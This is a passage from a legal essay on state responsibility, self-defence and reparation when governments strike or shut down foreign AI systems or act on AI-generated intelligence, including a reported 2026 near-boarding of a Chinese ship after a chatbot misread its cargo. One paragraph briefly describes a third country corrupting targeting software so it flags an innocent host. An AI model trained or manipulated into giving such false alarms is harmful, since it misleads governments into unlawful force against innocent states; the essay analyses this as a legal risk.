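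Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", so a reasonable but mistaken belief that one has occurred is not enough. The articles on state responsibility list six circumstances that can excuse a breach, and mistake is not among them. CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)* finds few legal authorities who would add it, and notes that these few often do not give their reasons.

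If a mistaken strike were excused as lawful self-defence, the host would also have no right to defend itself, because a state cannot use self-defence against lawful force. An innocent country could not lawfully resist the bombing for as long as the attacker's mistake remained reasonable.

A piece in RMLNLU Law Review favours strict liability, under which the state that acted is responsible however careful it was. A student thesis by Regojo Montero suggests a compromise: a reasonable mistake would reduce the reparation owed but would not excuse the breach. This compromise seems the best rule for AI emergencies, because the host state keeps its rights and receives some payment, while the acting state has a reason to take care. However, the articles on state responsibility do not clearly provide for such a reduction, so a court might still award the full amount.

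### The care a state must take when AI informs the decision

Whether a mistake was reasonable depends on how the government reached its decision, and AI may soon do much of the work of reaching it. Governments have said little about what care they must take when they rely on AI in this way. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys found that the papers the United States, Russia and China submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018 did not consider how the law on starting a war would apply.

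Some legal scholars have recently proposed that a state should have to act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. It would need to train its software on enough reliable data and test it in realistic conditions. It should also have friendly experts try to hack the software and see how it reacts to another country's AI. Some scholars would also require an "abundance of caution", which would make these extra checks compulsory even if most states thought them unnecessary. This work mostly concerns weapons that fire without a human decision, but the same precautions make sense for software that only advises ministers.

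A third country might corrupt the software so that it flags an innocent host. The deceived state would have a grievance against that country, but it would still have carried out the strike. International law's rules on coercion would not cover the deceived state, because it was tricked rather than coerced. That state would also find it hard to call its mistake reasonable if it had never tested the software against tampering.

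### An illustration of a misleading warning

A warning method can seem very accurate even when most of its alarms are false. As an invented example, suppose a government examines 10,000 suspected AI systems abroad, of which 2% are dangerous. Its method catches 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 190 dangerous systems and 490 others, so about 72% of its alarms would be false.

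| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 flagged systems, 190 (about 28%) are dangerous. A minister who heard that the method "catches 95%" might think that a flagged system was 95% likely to be dangerous. If the minister ordered strikes on that basis, almost three quarters of them would hit harmless systems. Most of the alarms are false because harmless systems far outnumber dangerous ones.

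A second alarm, from a test with the same error rates, would raise the figure to about 88% if the two tests' mistakes were independent. If both tests used the same logs or the same AI model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second alarm would add much less. If investigators had already used other evidence to narrow the list to systems of which half were dangerous, a single alarm would mean a 95% chance that the system was dangerous.

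A 28% chance that a system was dangerous would not meet even the weakest usual standard of proof, which is "more likely than not". It would justify calling the host state and examining the system more closely. A government that attacked on this evidence could not convincingly call its error reasonable, because by its own figures it would probably be wrong.

### The Chinese ship in the spring of 2026

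The United States may already have come close to using force because of an AI error. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, described a US military plan to intercept a Chinese ship by force after a chatbot helped produce a false report about the ship's cargo. Biddle argued that the incident could have led to human extinction.

The original account is CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which cites four anonymous sources. They said an analyst had used a chatbot to examine secret intelligence and public information about the ship, including details from its cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into an intelligence report, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's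 false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and found the error.

Nobody has independently confirmed CNN's story in public. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it entirely to CNN, as does the Chinese coverage in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senior senators demanded an investigation, but their letter cites public reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

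The number of articles therefore adds little to the evidence. The International Court of Justice warned in the Nicaragua case that widespread reports derived from a single source have no more value as evidence than that source. CNN's account is detailed and plausible, but it remains an allegation. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* finds too little public evidence to tell whether boarding the ship would have led to a clash.

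If the account is accurate, it also suggests that reasonable care includes checking the original intelligence before a strike. The officials found the mistake that way, and they had time to do so even with aircraft already in the air. A government that skipped such a check could not easily claim that its mistake was unavoidable.

### When the strike destroys the evidence

A successful strike may destroy the only proof that it was justified, because the logs showing what the AI system was planning would probably be in the targeted building. If no attack followed, the acting state would say that the strike had prevented one, and the host state would deny that one had been coming. The acting state bears the burden of proof, so it would lose if the judges could not decide.

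The United States faced a similar problem in August 1998, when it destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. It claimed the factory was linked to chemical weapons, and its main public evidence was a soil sample an agent had collected before the attack. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, but the Council never did, and the American claim remains unproven.

Nuclear sites are easier to investigate after an attack than AI data centres, because software destroyed with its servers leaves no residue comparable to nuclear material. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at al-Kibar in 2008, although Israel had bombed the site and Syria had cleared it.

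The acting state could prepare for this by recording the system's traffic and copying any logs it could lawfully obtain. It could also give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of these records, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint would show that nobody had edited the records after the strike, but not that they were genuine to begin with. A remote shutdown that left the system's files intact would be better, because outside experts could examine them. But the host would then control the evidence and might tamper with it, so the two governments would need to agree quickly on who should guard the computers.

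### Stopping, repairing and paying

A state that has acted unlawfully must end any continuing breach and may have to give assurances that it will not repeat it. It must also make full reparation for the injury, starting with restitution, which means restoring things as they were. Restitution for a remote shutdown might only require giving back access to the computers. The acting state would mostly have to pay compensation after a missile strike, which can cover deaths, destroyed equipment and lost profits that the claimant can prove.

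Such awards can be slow and much smaller than the claim. The Democratic Republic of the Congo claimed more than $11 billion from Uganda, and the Court awarded it $325 million in 2022, just over 16 years after its judgment on the war. Iraq paid far more for invading Kuwait, about $52 billion, because the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue, which the Council would not do to a permanent member.

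The AI system itself would be hard to value. A model may cost billions of dollars to train, but if it was dangerous, the host might have had to delete it anyway. In that case, a court could reasonably award less for the loss of the model and still award full compensation for the building and the people killed.

The acting state may have to pay compensation even if it was entitled to act. Article 27 of the articles on state responsibility leaves open when a state with a valid excuse, such as necessity, must compensate for material loss, and how much it must pay. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that necessity would not have freed it from compensating its partner. Article 27 also requires a state to resume its duties once the excuse no longer applies, so a government that had locked an AI system's accounts would have to restore access when the danger was over.

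Since the article also covers self-defence, the host in Case 1 could ask for payment after a lawful strike. It would get more sympathy than an attacker because it had tried to stop the attack and lost a building through no fault of its own.

### Prosecuting leaders for aggression

International law can also hold leaders personally responsible. The International Criminal Court has been able to try the crime of aggression since July 2018. The crime applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, and only to force that manifestly violates the UN Charter by its "character, gravity and scale". The acts that can qualify include bombing another state's territory, but a single strike with a plausible claim of self-defence might not be a manifest violation, and a reversible remote shutdown almost certainly would not be.

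The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of a state that has not joined it for aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not members, and the first three could veto a referral. Sitting presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers are also immune from prosecution in other countries' courts.

Mistake is also a stronger defence for leaders than for their states. Article 32 of the court's statute, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Mistake of fact*, allows the defence when the mistake means the accused lacked the required state of mind. A president who honestly but carelessly believed an attack was under way might therefore be acquitted, even if the state had to pay for the damage.

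The International Criminal Court's exemption for non-members applies only to aggression. If the host country is a member, prosecutors can charge foreign nationals with war crimes committed on its territory, although the United States disputes this for its own citizens. A leader who ordered a missile strike on a civilian data centre might therefore be more likely to be prosecuted for choosing that target than for starting the conflict.

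### Two ways of being lenient

Judges and governments may find a state's reason for breaking the law understandable and still consider the act unlawful. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice found that Britain's minesweeping in Albanian waters was unlawful, but held that declaring this was sufficient satisfaction for Albania, so Britain paid nothing for the breach.

One objection is that a declaration of illegality has so few consequences that governments might accept it and act anyway. The Corfu Channel case is also a poor precedent for a missile strike, because Britain's minesweepers killed nobody and Albania had asked only for a declaration. A state whose citizens had died in a strike on a data centre would ask for much more. But a court could award compensation for the deaths while still recognising that the acting state had faced a difficult choice.

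The other approach comes from NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia during the Kosovo war. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an expert group initiated by the Swedish government, concluded in 2000 that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the campaign had freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. Supporters could also note that the Council had voted 12 to 3 against a Russian-backed demand that the bombing stop.

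The main objection is that no one has authority to decide what is legitimate. The commission was not a court, and the Group of 77, which then had 133 mostly developing countries, rejected a right of humanitarian intervention the same year. Another objection is that powerful states will apply the label "legitimate" to their friends' actions. Defenders of the label can answer that the law sometimes fails to prevent atrocities, and that admitting a breach does less harm than pretending the Charter permits it.

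For AI, the Corfu Channel approach seems safer. Judges make the decision and fit the remedy to what the acting state did, whereas calling an action "illegal but legitimate" can end the discussion before anyone has compensated the victims. Journalists could also interview refugees from Kosovo, while in Cases 2 and 3 an appeal to legitimacy would rest on a catastrophe that had not happened. But a court can use the Corfu Channel approach only if it has jurisdiction, and it probably would not have it in a dispute between the United States and China.

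### If the danger proves real, unproven or false

The table compares the possible findings about a missile strike under the two main rules on mistake.

| What investigators find | If the law excuses no mistakes | If it excuses reasonable mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| An armed attack was under way or imminent | Lawful if necessary and proportionate, unless the law requires an attack to have begun | The same, though a state that had no good evidence might lose |
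| The system was dangerous, but no attack was imminent | Unlawful | Unlawful unless the state reasonably believed an attack was imminent |
| Nobody can tell | The acting state probably loses, because it has not proved an attack | It could win by proving that its belief was reasonable |
| The system was harmless | Unlawful, with full reparation due | Lawful only if the belief was reasonable and the force otherwise met the law's limits |

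Finding a dangerous system in the ruins would not by itself justify the strike. It would show that the acting state's experts were right to worry, but not that the system was about to attack anyone. Other governments would probably still be more forgiving, and a court might reduce the compensation the acting state owed.

A government might also be right by luck. If it bombed a data centre because of a rumour, and logs recovered elsewhere later showed that an attack had been an hour away, the strict rule would treat it better than a careful government that had made an unavoidable mistake. This is an argument for judging the quality of the decision as well as the facts.

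Case 3 would nearly always fall in the third row. If the acting state destroyed the rival's project before it produced superintelligence, investigators could examine every surviving document and still not know how the rival government would have used superintelligence.
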